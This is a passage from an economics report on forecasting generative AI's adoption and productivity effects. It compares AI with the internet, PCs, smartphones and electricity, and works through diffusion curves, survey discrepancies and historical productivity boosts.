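| Reaching users | Many households had to buy a computer and a connection | People had to buy a new device | Works on devices and networks people already have |
| Cost of one more use | Close to zero for most web pages | Close to zero for most apps | Chip time and electricity for every answer |
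| Life of the main equipment | Decades for fibre, a few years for servers | A few years for phones, longer for masts | A few years for chips, decades for buildings |
| Limits one year ahead | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Role in research | Helps researchers share information | Small | Can do some of the research itself |

AI's early growth is a poor guide to its eventual size because internet and smartphone companies had already done the slow, expensive work of getting its users online.

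Running costs matter more for profit than for output, because a customer may gain a great deal from an answer that is expensive to produce. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them more than expected. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, but models that reason through a problem at length use more computing for each answer. A typical use can therefore cost more even as the same result gets cheaper.

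The falling price of computing also explains why the equipment becomes outdated so quickly. Baily and colleagues compare two Nvidia graphics cards, one from 2007 and one from 2024. A trillion calculations per second cost $1,163 on the older card and $20 on the newer one, a fall of about 21% a year. At that rate, a new chip does the same work as a five-year-old chip for about 30% of what the old one cost. Prices for data-centre chips may change at a different rate, but a company that builds too early can't count on its chips holding their value the way a telecoms company's fibre might.

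In November 2025, Evans conceded one real difference between AI and earlier platforms, which is that nobody knows how much better language models can get. Nobody making phones in 2008 expected the next model to run for a year on one charge, because engineers understood batteries. Even people at the same company disagree about how far language models will go. Evans quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who says that the race to AGI is on, and the more cautious Hassabis. This uncertainty makes the range of possible outcomes wider than the history of earlier platforms would suggest, though it doesn't mean that AI will be bigger than the internet.

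### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues, at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, ask what kind of invention generative AI is. Generative AI produces text, images, computer code and other material. Their answer bears on how long any boost to growth would last.

The light bulb had a level effect, a one-time rise in productivity that is complete once every workplace has electric light. The electric dynamo is an example of a general-purpose technology because it prompted other inventions. Factory owners could give each machine its own motor instead of driving everything from one steam engine through belts, and this let them rearrange the whole factory. The microscope is an example of an invention of a method of invention because it made research itself more productive.

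Suppose an invention like the light bulb raises output by 2% over ten years. Growth is about 0.2 percentage points a year higher during that decade, then returns to its earlier rate. If an invention like the dynamo prompts another invention with the same effect every five years, two of them will usually be spreading at once, and growth stays about 0.4 points higher until the inventions stop coming. An invention like the microscope increases the number of inventions in every field, so its effect could last even longer, unless the remaining discoveries become harder to make.

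Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. The evidence is uneven.

Baily and colleagues find wide use the hardest of the three marks of a general-purpose technology to establish. They cite a Census Bureau survey in which about 9% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2025, although Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census figures showing that a quarter of businesses use AI. As evidence that AI leads to further inventions, they cite coding assistants, more capable robots and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps. Their example of JPMorgan Chase's contract-review software, which reportedly saved 360,000 hours of work, is weak because the software dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The case for continued improvement is the clearest, because models have become more capable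 even with the same amount of data and computing.

Their evidence for the microscope comes mostly from signs that researchers are using AI:

- Patents related to AI rose by about 50% after 2018 and have stayed at that level since 2019. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT.
- Scientists make up 0.9% of American workers, but tasks linked to their jobs accounted for 6.4% of requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Many of these requests had little to do with discovery, since tasks of that kind made up only 0.9% of all requests.
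- From 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when they discussed their results with investors.

None of these figures measures whether research produces more for the same money. Baily and colleagues cited a study that appeared to measure this for materials science, but withdrew the citation after the author's university and other researchers questioned whether the work was genuine. They also describe The AI Scientist, an early system whose makers said it could write a publishable paper for $15. Independent evaluators found that coding errors had ruined five of its twelve experiments.

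The test is more useful for judging how long AI's effect might last than how large it might be. Baily and colleagues list the internet as a general-purpose technology and class the protocol it runs on as an invention of a method of invention. The internet therefore passes their test too, and the productivity surge that came with it lasted about a decade. AI could also pass and have a smaller effect than the internet, or a much larger one. They expect AI to make a "noteworthy contribution" to the level of productivity, with a wide range of plausible outcomes, but warn that it could take a long time. Most of computing's basic inventions existed by the end of the 1940s, and the surge in productivity came some fifty years later.

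### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that history is still a good guide. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread only as quickly as people and organisations change. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that are often treated as one: inventing better AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. Fast progress in methods doesn't make product development or adoption equally fast. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to buy software, satisfy regulators, train staff and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of the dynamo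 for similar reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

Their critics think AI will escape this pattern by doing AI research. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines an AI company whose models take over its programming and then its research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. Even if hospitals were slow to adopt AI, the company could use each new model in its own research immediately, with no sales process and hardly any staff to retrain. If that happened, the steam engine and the internet would be poor comparisons, because neither could design its own successor.

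When Baily and colleagues looked for evidence of this kind in 2025, they found early research agents with serious faults. The evidence from 2026 is much stronger. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems. One of Anthropic's internal models found the central algorithm with no human input, whereas a microscope only helps a scientist to see something.

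Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof and no factory has to change. AI research, by contrast, needs experiments, which take time and expensive chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose those experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the test covered the model's judgement about what to try and what to conclude.

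This result matters because experiments are the obvious bottleneck. Suppose a research project spends two thirds of its time on thinking and programming and one third on waiting for experiments. Even if AI makes the thinking and programming instantaneous, the project finishes only three times as fast. If better choices of experiments also cut the waiting time by a factor of 2.3, it finishes about seven times as fast. The shares are invented, and a real laboratory would run into other limits, but the example shows why better judgement about experiments could be worth more than faster programming.

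Outside the laboratories, Narayanan and Kapoor's account still fits well. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. AI methods are advancing in a way that has no good precedent, but most companies are changing about as slowly as the history of computing would suggest. The two sides disagree about whether faster research will soon make companies change faster too, for example by producing AI that can do a whole job without anyone reorganising the work around it.

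For forecasts of the next few years, the internet and other technologies that reached mass use are still the best comparison group for estimating how firms will respond to AI. Longer-range forecasts need a separate estimate of the chance that automated research breaks the pattern, because Kahneman and Tversky's method will almost never predict a result more extreme than any in the group. They defended this limitation on the grounds that a forecaster who tries to spot the rare exceptions will also mistake many ordinary cases for exceptions. The backers of virtual reality and web3, for example, wrongly thought their technologies were exceptions.

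## Forecasting adoption from earlier diffusion curves

Forecasters usually estimate adoption with a diffusion curve, which plots the share of people or firms using a technology over time. Most of these curves are S-shaped, because use grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off at the adoption ceiling, which may be well below 100%.

### The logistic curve

The simplest formula that produces an S is the logistic curve:

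S(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − m)))

- S(t) is the share of people using the technology at time t, measured in years.
- L is the adoption ceiling.
- k is the growth rate, which sets how steep the S is.
- m is the midpoint, the date when the share reaches half the ceiling.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The formula assumes that people pick up a technology from those who already use it, so growth is fastest when there are many users to learn from and many people left to persuade. The share of people who use it, S, grows by k × S × (1 − S/L) percentage points a year, where L is the ceiling and k sets the speed of adoption. If the ceiling is 80% and k is 0.5, the share grows by 1.9 points a year when 4% of people are users, 10 points at 40%, and 1.9 points again at 76%.

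A forecaster who assumes a ceiling needs only two observations to fit the curve, because the formula rearranges into a straight line, where ln is the natural logarithm:

ln(S ÷ (L − S)) = k × (t − m)

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. When 4% of people use a technology, lowering its ceiling from 80% to 40% reduces growth only from 1.9 to 1.8 percentage points a year, a difference too small for any survey to detect.

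### The Bass model

The logistic curve doesn't explain why anyone would be the first user. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, dealt with this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) by giving people two reasons to adopt: they hear about a product from advertising or the news, or they copy other users. In his model:

growth in F per year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

- F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so the share of the whole population is L × F.
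- p is the coefficient of innovation, the rate at which people adopt without being influenced by other users.
- q is the coefficient of imitation, which measures how strongly existing users draw in new ones.

If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve with k equal to q. In *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann (1990) averaged more than 200 published estimates and got about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, adoption starts at a rate of about 3% of eventual adopters a year, and the rate peaks after about six years.

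Generative AI's early adoption was much faster than the Bass model predicts with average parameters. About 45% of working-age Americans were using it within two years of ChatGPT's launch. If adoption levels off at 95% and q, the influence of existing users, is the usual 0.38, then p, the rate of adoption without that influence, has to be about 0.27, nine times the average. That curve predicts 64% adoption by August 2025 and 75% by May 2026, but the actual figures were about 55% and 62%. Existing devices and connections sped up ChatGPT's early adoption but didn't make the remaining people easier to persuade.

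Bass designed his model for first purchases of goods such as televisions, so its count of adopters can only rise. Surveys of AI adoption measure current use, so the share of users can fall if people stop.

### How fast earlier technologies spread

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares adoption of the PC and the internet, counting from the first mass-market version of each. For smartphones, the nearest equivalent is the Pew Research Center's series on how many American adults own one.

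| Technology and starting date | Early | Middle | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC (IBM PC, August 1981) | 20% after 3 years | About 40% after 12 years | 66% after 20 years |
| Internet (end of the government backbone, April 1995) | About 20% after 2 years | About 40% after 5 years | 75% after 20 years |
| Smartphone (iPhone, June 2007) | 35% after 4 years | 56% after 6 years | 81% after 12 years |

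The rows don't cover quite the same people. The PC figures are for people aged 18 to 64, the internet figures include children and pensioners, and the smartphone figures count owners instead of users. These differences are small compared with the gap between the PC and the other two technologies. A household that wanted a PC in the 1980s had to spend well over a thousand dollars on a machine with few obvious uses at home. By 1995, many households that went online already had a computer.

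The same technologies reached different countries at very different times. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated each country's adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption there. The average lag was 45 years, though it was shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

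Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been adopting new technologies with shorter lags behind rich countries, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. People in most countries could open ChatGPT within months of its release, so the lag in first adoption is close to zero, and nearly all of the difference between countries may come from how intensively they use AI. A world forecast that assumes every country will follow the American curve is therefore likely to be too high.

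### A survey that copied the computer questions of 1984

The best comparison between AI and earlier technologies is in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 modelled on the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly labour force survey. They questioned about 5,000 people in August 2024 and another 5,300 in November, then weighted the answers so that the sample matched the government's figures for characteristics such as age, education, employment and occupation.

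In October 1984 the government survey asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. Bick and colleagues defined generative AI, gave examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They also asked about use outside work. Because the wording of the job questions is so similar, a difference in reported use between the two technologies is less likely to come from how the surveys asked about it.

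An online panel could attract people who like technology, so Bick and colleagues checked their results against other surveys. A second online survey in December 2024 found a similar share of users, 41% compared with 40%. A Pew survey that recruited people by post and included some without internet access found that 27% of adults under 65 had tried ChatGPT by February 2024. Bick and colleagues' figure was 29%, half a year later. Their panel doesn't seem to have overstated adoption by much.

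#### Why 39% became 45%

The first version of the study reported that 39.4% of working-age adults used generative AI in August 2024. The published version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), puts the figure for late 2024 at 45%. The estimate rose because the economists found a flaw in the order of their questions, not because more people had started using generative AI.

The original survey first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and anyone who answered no skipped the rest. In August 2025, Bick and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to either this order or a new one, which asked about use first and let only non-users say they had never heard of generative AI. The share who had heard of it was 79.6% with the old order and 88.4% with the new one. Among those who had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups, so the old order had been screening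 out users as well as non-users. Some respondents may have answered no because they guessed it would shorten the survey.

The economists then gave more weight to users in the 2024 surveys, which raised the estimated share of users by five or six percentage points. This assumes that the flaw was as large in 2024 as in 2025, and they have decent evidence that it was. Under the old question order, almost the same share of people said they had heard of generative AI in both years. Awareness should have risen in a year when use rose by ten points, so the question was probably measuring something else, such as respondents' patience. The new order is also closer to the 1984 survey, which asked about computers directly.

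#### Use at work and use at home

Total use of generative AI reached 45% after two years, while total use of the PC reached 20% after three. The gap was much smaller at work. Before the revision, Bick and colleagues found that 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer for theirs in 1984. Outside work, the shares were 34% for AI and 5% for the PC, so nonwork use accounted for most of AI's lead.

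The revision somewhat widened the gap at work. Bick, Blandin and Deming's updated series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, shows a share of 33% in August 2024 and 31% in November. In the published study, they now describe AI's adoption at work as faster than the PC's.

Similar rates of use at work don't imply similar benefits. An employer that bought a PC in 1984 presumably expected it to earn back its cost, whereas an employee can try a free chatbot when work is slow. An analyst forecasting output might therefore treat AI as slightly behind the PC at the same age, even though a larger share of people use it.

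The early users of computers and AI were similar in some ways. Workers with degrees were about twice as likely as other workers to use computers in 1984 and AI in 2024. The clearest difference is that women were more likely than men to use computers, because so many secretaries used them, while men were more likely to use AI.

### When does the clock start?

AI's lead depends partly on the starting dates. Bick and colleagues say they chose theirs in part by asking ChatGPT when the first mass-market version of each technology came out. The answers are reasonable, but other dates are possible. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, four years before the IBM PC. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in June 2020. The starting date for AI in general could be at least as early as October 2011, when Apple put the voice assistant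 Siri on the iPhone.

| Technology | Starting point | Time to reach about 40% (45% for AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Under 2 years |
| Generative AI | GPT-3, June 2020 | About 4 years |
| Generative AI | Siri, October 2011 | Almost 13 years |
| Internet | End of the government backbone, April 1995 | About 5 years |
| Internet | Mosaic browser, April 1993 | About 7 years |
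| PC | IBM PC, August 1981 | About 12 years |
| PC | Apple II and its rivals, 1977 | About 16 years |

AI has spread faster than the PC or the internet if an analyst counts from the first mass-market product for each. The same is true counting from an early product used mostly by enthusiasts and developers, such as GPT-3 for AI, Mosaic for the internet and the Apple II for the PC. AI looks slower than the PC only with an unfair comparison, such as counting from Siri's release without also counting everyone who had ever talked to a phone as an AI user. Starting with Siri implies a much broader definition of AI, and the share of users should reflect it.

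Another comparison, which needs no starting date, is how fast each technology grew once it had reached a similar share of people. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the share using generative AI rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026, or about 10 points a year. The internet went from about 40% to 60% in roughly two years, also about 10 points a year. Smartphone ownership grew slightly faster, from 35% to 56% in exactly two years. The PC gained about 3 points a year between its twelfth and twentieth years.

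By this measure, AI is spreading about as fast as the internet and the smartphone did. Its record-breaking start gave it a lead of a few years but did not make it grow faster afterwards. The adoption evidence so far therefore fits the same-size claim rather well. Changing the starting date does not affect a logistic forecast, because it relabels the years without changing the shape of the curve.

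### Why surveys in late 2026 disagree

Anyone looking for the current share of AI users will find figures from 16% to 62%. Nearly all of them could be right.

The highest estimate comes from the same team's latest study, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 62% of working-age adults used generative AI in May 2026. It found that 55% used it outside work and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a page that collects adoption surveys and was last updated in November 2026, uses the same 62% as its main figure. It also shows that surveys of workers have begun to diverge, with two showing continued growth and a third, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, showing a fall.

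Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that, as of August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a summer survey of 38,375 adults, found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month.

Figures for businesses are lower. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. About 17% said yes in November 2025 and 25% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official results by the consultancy Kent Applied. But FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. That figure is based on data from Ramp, a provider of payment cards and bill-paying software, whose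 customers are not a random sample of American firms.

| What the survey counts | Share | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI for anything | 62% | Bick and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup, August 2026 |
| Businesses that pay for AI | Over 50% | FRED Blog, September 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | Bick and colleagues, May 2026 |
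| Workers who use AI for work at least monthly | 45% | Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% | Gallup, August 2026 |
| Businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | 25% | Census Bureau, via Kent Applied, October 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup, August 2026 |

#### Counting firms or workers

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compared several surveys from late 2025 that had the same problem. In one, 18% of firms used AI. In another, 41% of workers used generative AI. In a third, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce, and firms that used large language models employed 54%.

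Allen thinks most of the difference comes from what each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI. By October 2026 about 41% of them did, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

The figures can differ widely even when everyone answers truthfully. For example, an economy might have 95 firms with 10 workers each and five with 400 each. If 19 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, then 23% of firms use it, but those firms employ 61% of all workers. If half the workers at those firms use it themselves, 30% of all workers use AI.

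An investor estimating how many subscriptions AI companies could sell needs the share of workers employed at firms that use AI, which Allen treats as an upper limit on the share with access to it at work. The Census figure is more useful for finding out whether small businesses are changing.

#### Changing the question

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". A restaurant that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT might reasonably have said no. The bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms answering yes rose from roughly 10% to 17%. In manufacturing it more than doubled. The increase came mostly from the new wording, so an analyst who joined the two series would overstate how quickly adoption grew in the autumn of 2025.

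The bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. To comply with an executive order, it now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this was formerly called AI. Some respondents will probably be unsure whether tools such as spreadsheet assistants count, so figures from before and after that date may not be comparable either.

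Survey results also depend on who answers. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, while employees sometimes use it without telling anyone. Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major reason for the differences, since executives already report very high rates. All of these surveys miss people who don't realise they are using AI, for instance when their email program suggests the end of a sentence.

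### Intensity of use

The share of people who ever use AI is the least useful of these numbers for an economic forecast. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. It assisted only 6.3% of all work hours. A forecaster who multiplied the gain per assisted hour by the 45% of workers who use AI for their jobs, rather than by the 6.3% of hours, would overstate the total effect about sevenfold.

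The share of assisted hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in less than two years, according to the blog. A 39% rise in the number of weekly users over roughly the same period accounts for about three quarters of that growth. The blog concludes that existing users were relying on AI more heavily, but Bick and colleagues' September 2026 paper finds that the average time work users spent with generative AI each week was flat between November 2024 and May 2026.

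Gallup's figures look more encouraging. A year earlier, Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* had reported Gallup's finding that 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. The share using it at least a few times a year has since grown by less than a fifth, to 53%, while the share using it daily has grown by more than half, to 16%. Both sets of results can be true if experienced users are doing more with AI while newcomers, who use it only a little, lower the average.

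Other surveys also suggest light use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of American workers account for more than half of all the hours that workers say AI saves them, so a change in the number of heavy users could affect that total far more than a similar change in the number of occasional users.

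Bick and colleagues call the current pattern "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of their main tasks they used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it for at least one task, but the share was above 70% in only about one occupation in six. No single task had more than 70% of workers using AI for it. Even people doing nearly the same job differ in their use of it. Workers who had used AI for longer used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that people first learn to use it where the benefit is obvious and then try it elsewhere. If so, the number of tasks each worker uses AI for could keep rising long after the number of users levels off, and any gain in productivity may come even later.

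### Fitting a curve to AI

The quarterly surveys now cover a long enough period to try a forecast. The example uses two observations of generative AI adoption among working-age adults, 44.6% in August 2024 and 54.5% in August 2025. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) originally reported the second figure as 54.6%, which makes no practical difference.

The forecaster has to assume a ceiling on adoption, and could base it on either PCs or the internet. PC use was about 70% in 2003, 22 years after the IBM PC was released. Internet use reached about 90% in 2021 and could plausibly rise a little further, to about 95%.

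With a ceiling of 70%, ln(S ÷ (L − S)) is 0.56 in August 2024 and 1.26 in August 2025, so k is 0.70. By August 2028, four years after the first observation, the logarithm reaches 0.56 + 4 × 0.70 = 3.36, which corresponds to a share of about 68%. With a ceiling of 95%, the two logarithms are −0.12 and 0.30, k is 0.42, and the share in August 2028 is about 78%.

| Date | Ceiling of 70% | Ceiling of 95% | Survey result |
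|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 56.5% | 57.0% | 55.9% |
| February 2026 | 58.3% | 59.3% | 57.9% |
| May 2026 | 59.9% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| August 2026 | 61.3% | 63.9% | |
| August 2028 | 67.6% | 78.5% | |

The survey result was closer to the lower curve in February 2026 and closer to the higher one three months later. With about 5,000 respondents, each result has a margin of error of at least ±1.4 percentage points. The two curves were never more than 1.7 points apart during the period with data, but by 2028 they differ by 11 points, or more than 20 million people.

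Errors in the starting data also grow over the course of the forecast. If the true share in August 2025 was 1.4 points lower or higher than the survey found, the 2028 forecast with the 95% ceiling ranges from 75% to 82%. Misdating the data matters just as much. The published 45% for late 2024 combines the August and November surveys. Treating it as a November figure makes AI's next ten-point gain appear to take nine months instead of a year, which raises the same 2028 forecast to 83%.

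#### Letting the data choose the ceiling

A forecaster could estimate the ceiling instead of assuming it. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three observations at equal intervals are enough to calculate them. The surveys of November 2024, August 2025 and May 2026 give a ceiling of 84%. Using the surveys from three months earlier in each case (August 2024, May 2025 and February 2026) gives 73%. The surveys of August 2024, February 2025 and August 2025 give 40%, which is below the share of people already using AI at the start. Fitting all eight quarterly results at once would smooth out some of this noise, but they cover less than two years of a process that may last twenty years.

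Better data would not solve the whole problem, because real diffusion curves are often not logistic. For example, the share of people using the internet was about 20% after two years and 60% after seven. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to those two points with a ceiling of 95% would have predicted about 95% after 20 years, but the actual share was 75%. With a ceiling of 70%, the forecast would have been 70%, which is closer, but use later rose to about 90%. The last people to go online were often older or poorer, or saw no need for it, and they took far longer to join than a symmetrical S-curve would predict.

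#### Evidence about the ceiling from outside the curve

Since the early curve can't show which ceiling is right, a forecaster needs other evidence. Lack of access is unlikely to limit AI adoption in the United States. In 2022 about 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with an internet connection, and many AI products are free. Companies are also adding AI features to search engines and phones, so people may become users without deciding to. The higher ceiling therefore seems more likely for total use, although reaching it could take much longer than the logistic curve suggests.

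The ceiling for use at work is probably lower. Bick and colleagues found that more than 80% of computer programmers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 14% of janitors and 5% of animal caretakers. A forecaster can estimate the overall ceiling by setting one for each group of jobs. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of workers are in jobs where use eventually reaches 85%, and the other 40% are in jobs where it reaches 15%, the overall ceiling is 57%, only 12 points above the share in May 2026. With inputs like these, use at work could level off soon even if nearly everyone used AI at home, though AI that controlled robots would change the inputs.

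Only 8% of receptionists used generative AI, though much of their work consists of handling information, which language models do well. Clerical workers in general use AI less than researchers' predictions of what it could do for them would suggest, perhaps because of rules about private data. If those barriers fall, the maximum share of workers who use AI will rise. Employers could also replace receptionists with software, in which case the share of workers using AI might hardly change even though AI did much more of the work.

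Executives expect little further spread of AI among firms. In the survey reported by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which covered seven countries in mid-2026, only 4% of firms on net expected to start using AI over the next three years. In most of the countries, firms expected their use of generative AI to decline. Many of the executives use AI for an hour or two a week, so they may be poor forecasters of it. But if they are roughly right, most of the growth in business use will come from firms that already have AI using it for more of their work, which adoption curves don't measure.

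## Estimating the productivity gain

After estimating how many people will use AI and how much, a forecaster estimates how much more the economy will produce as a result. Aghion and Bunel did this in two ways. In one, they assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by as much as an earlier technology did. In the other, they added up AI's savings on individual tasks, so the result can be used to check the historical comparison.

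### Borrowing a number from electricity or IT

For the comparison, Aghion and Bunel took the growth in labour productivity while a technology was spreading and subtracted the growth in the period before.

| Wave | Before | During | After | During minus before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–32) | 1.4% (1933–38) | 1.3 points |
| IT in the United States | 1.4% (1984–95) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–17) | 0.8 points |

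One forecast is that AI will add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade if it turns out like IT, and 1.3 points if it turns out like electricity. The boost is expected to end once the whole economy has adopted AI, so AI would raise the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. The estimates leave out 1914–1920 because of the First World War and the rebuilding that followed.

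An extra 0.8 percentage points of annual growth for ten years, as in the IT case, raises output in the tenth year by 1.008¹⁰ − 1, or about 8.3%. On a US GDP of $31.5 trillion, that is $2.6 trillion. The gain is only about $250 billion after one year and $1.3 trillion after five. An extra 1.3 points raises output in the tenth year by about 13.8%, or $4.3 trillion. These estimates hold GDP fixed at $31.5 trillion and assume that people work the same number of hours with AI as they would have without it.

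The estimated gain also depends on the baseline. Growth was slower after each wave than before it. A forecaster who thinks growth would have declined anyway could use the average of the growth rates before and after each wave as the baseline, which gives a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year for electricity and 1.0 for IT. This raises the ten-year gain for IT from 8.3% to 10.5%.

### Trying the method on the smartphone

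For the smartphone years, the same subtraction gives −1.2 points a year, which over ten years would leave output 11.4% lower, a loss of about $3.6 trillion a year. This result is absurd, but other data give the same difference as Aghion and Bunel's. Productivity at American businesses outside farming grew by about 2.7% a year in 1995–2006, according to Oliner and colleagues' growth accounts, and by 1.5% a year in 2007–2019, according to the official figures in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

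The result of the subtraction includes the effects of everything else that changed, including the financial crisis, as well as the technology's own effect. If phones added 0.1 points a year to growth, everything else reduced it by 1.3. The figures for electricity and IT also include other effects of unknown size, but those totals are positive, so they look like reasonable estimates of the technology's effect. Europe's growth in 1921–32, for example, probably reflects some late recovery from the war as well as the first years of the Depression.

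For IT, growth accounting provides a second estimate. By that estimate, IT added about 0.7 percentage points a year more to productivity growth in 1995–2006 than in the two decades before, close to Aghion and Bunel's 0.8. Their figure is therefore defensible for IT as a whole, but too high for the internet alone.

### Why electricity took thirty years

The subtraction gives the size of a productivity boost but not its timing. Aghion and Bunel took the timing from economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of how factories switched to electricity.

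Factories in the early 20th century still had the layout of water mills. A water wheel had turned a central shaft that ran through the building and drove all the machines, so similar machines had to stand side by side along it. Steam engines replaced the water wheel, and dynamos later began to replace steam engines, but factory owners kept the shaft and the old layout. In the 1910s, wiring and smaller motors finally let them remove the shaft and place machines in the order the work required, which led to the assembly line. Electricity's productivity gains arrived about thirty years after its invention.

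A company that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves its procedures unchanged is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept the central drive shaft. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's gains to come late for this reason, but they start counting in the 1990s, when software that learns from data began to displace software built from hand-written rules. A thirty-year delay from then would put the gains at about now, while the same delay from the release of ChatGPT would put them in 2052. As with adoption curves, the result depends heavily on the starting date, which here can shift the expected gains by a quarter of a century.

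A rule that uses adoption as well as dates is easier to check. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a 2023 forecast by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who observed that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. The Census Bureau found that a quarter of American firms were using AI in October 2026, which would put the boom some way off. However, the share of firms paying for an AI product was already above half, and on that measure the boom should be starting.

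The delay strongly affects a forecast with a fixed end date. If AI adds 0.8 percentage points to annual growth starting in 2024, output in 2034 is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. If the same boost starts in 2029, output in 2034 is only 4.1% higher.

### The productivity J-curve

In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a more general explanation of the delay. They called it the productivity J-curve because a graph of productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to invest in new procedures, training and data. According to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), this work takes time and money but produces little that statisticians can measure, so recorded productivity often slows at first and then speeds up as the investments mature.

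Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5%, although the five have made something valuable that the accounts mostly don't record. The next year all 100 employees go back to production, and the new procedures raise output to 108. Measured productivity rises by almost 14% in one year, but the firm produces only 8% more than it did at the start, and part of that 8% is the return on the redesign. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth in the first year and overstate it in the second.

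Across a whole economy, hidden investment lowers measured productivity growth only while that investment is increasing. If firms raised the share of working hours spent on redesign from zero to 2% over four years, measured productivity growth would be about half a percentage point a year lower during those years. This would hide more than half of a 0.8-point boost. The real effect is somewhat smaller because national accounts include software and research spending in investment.

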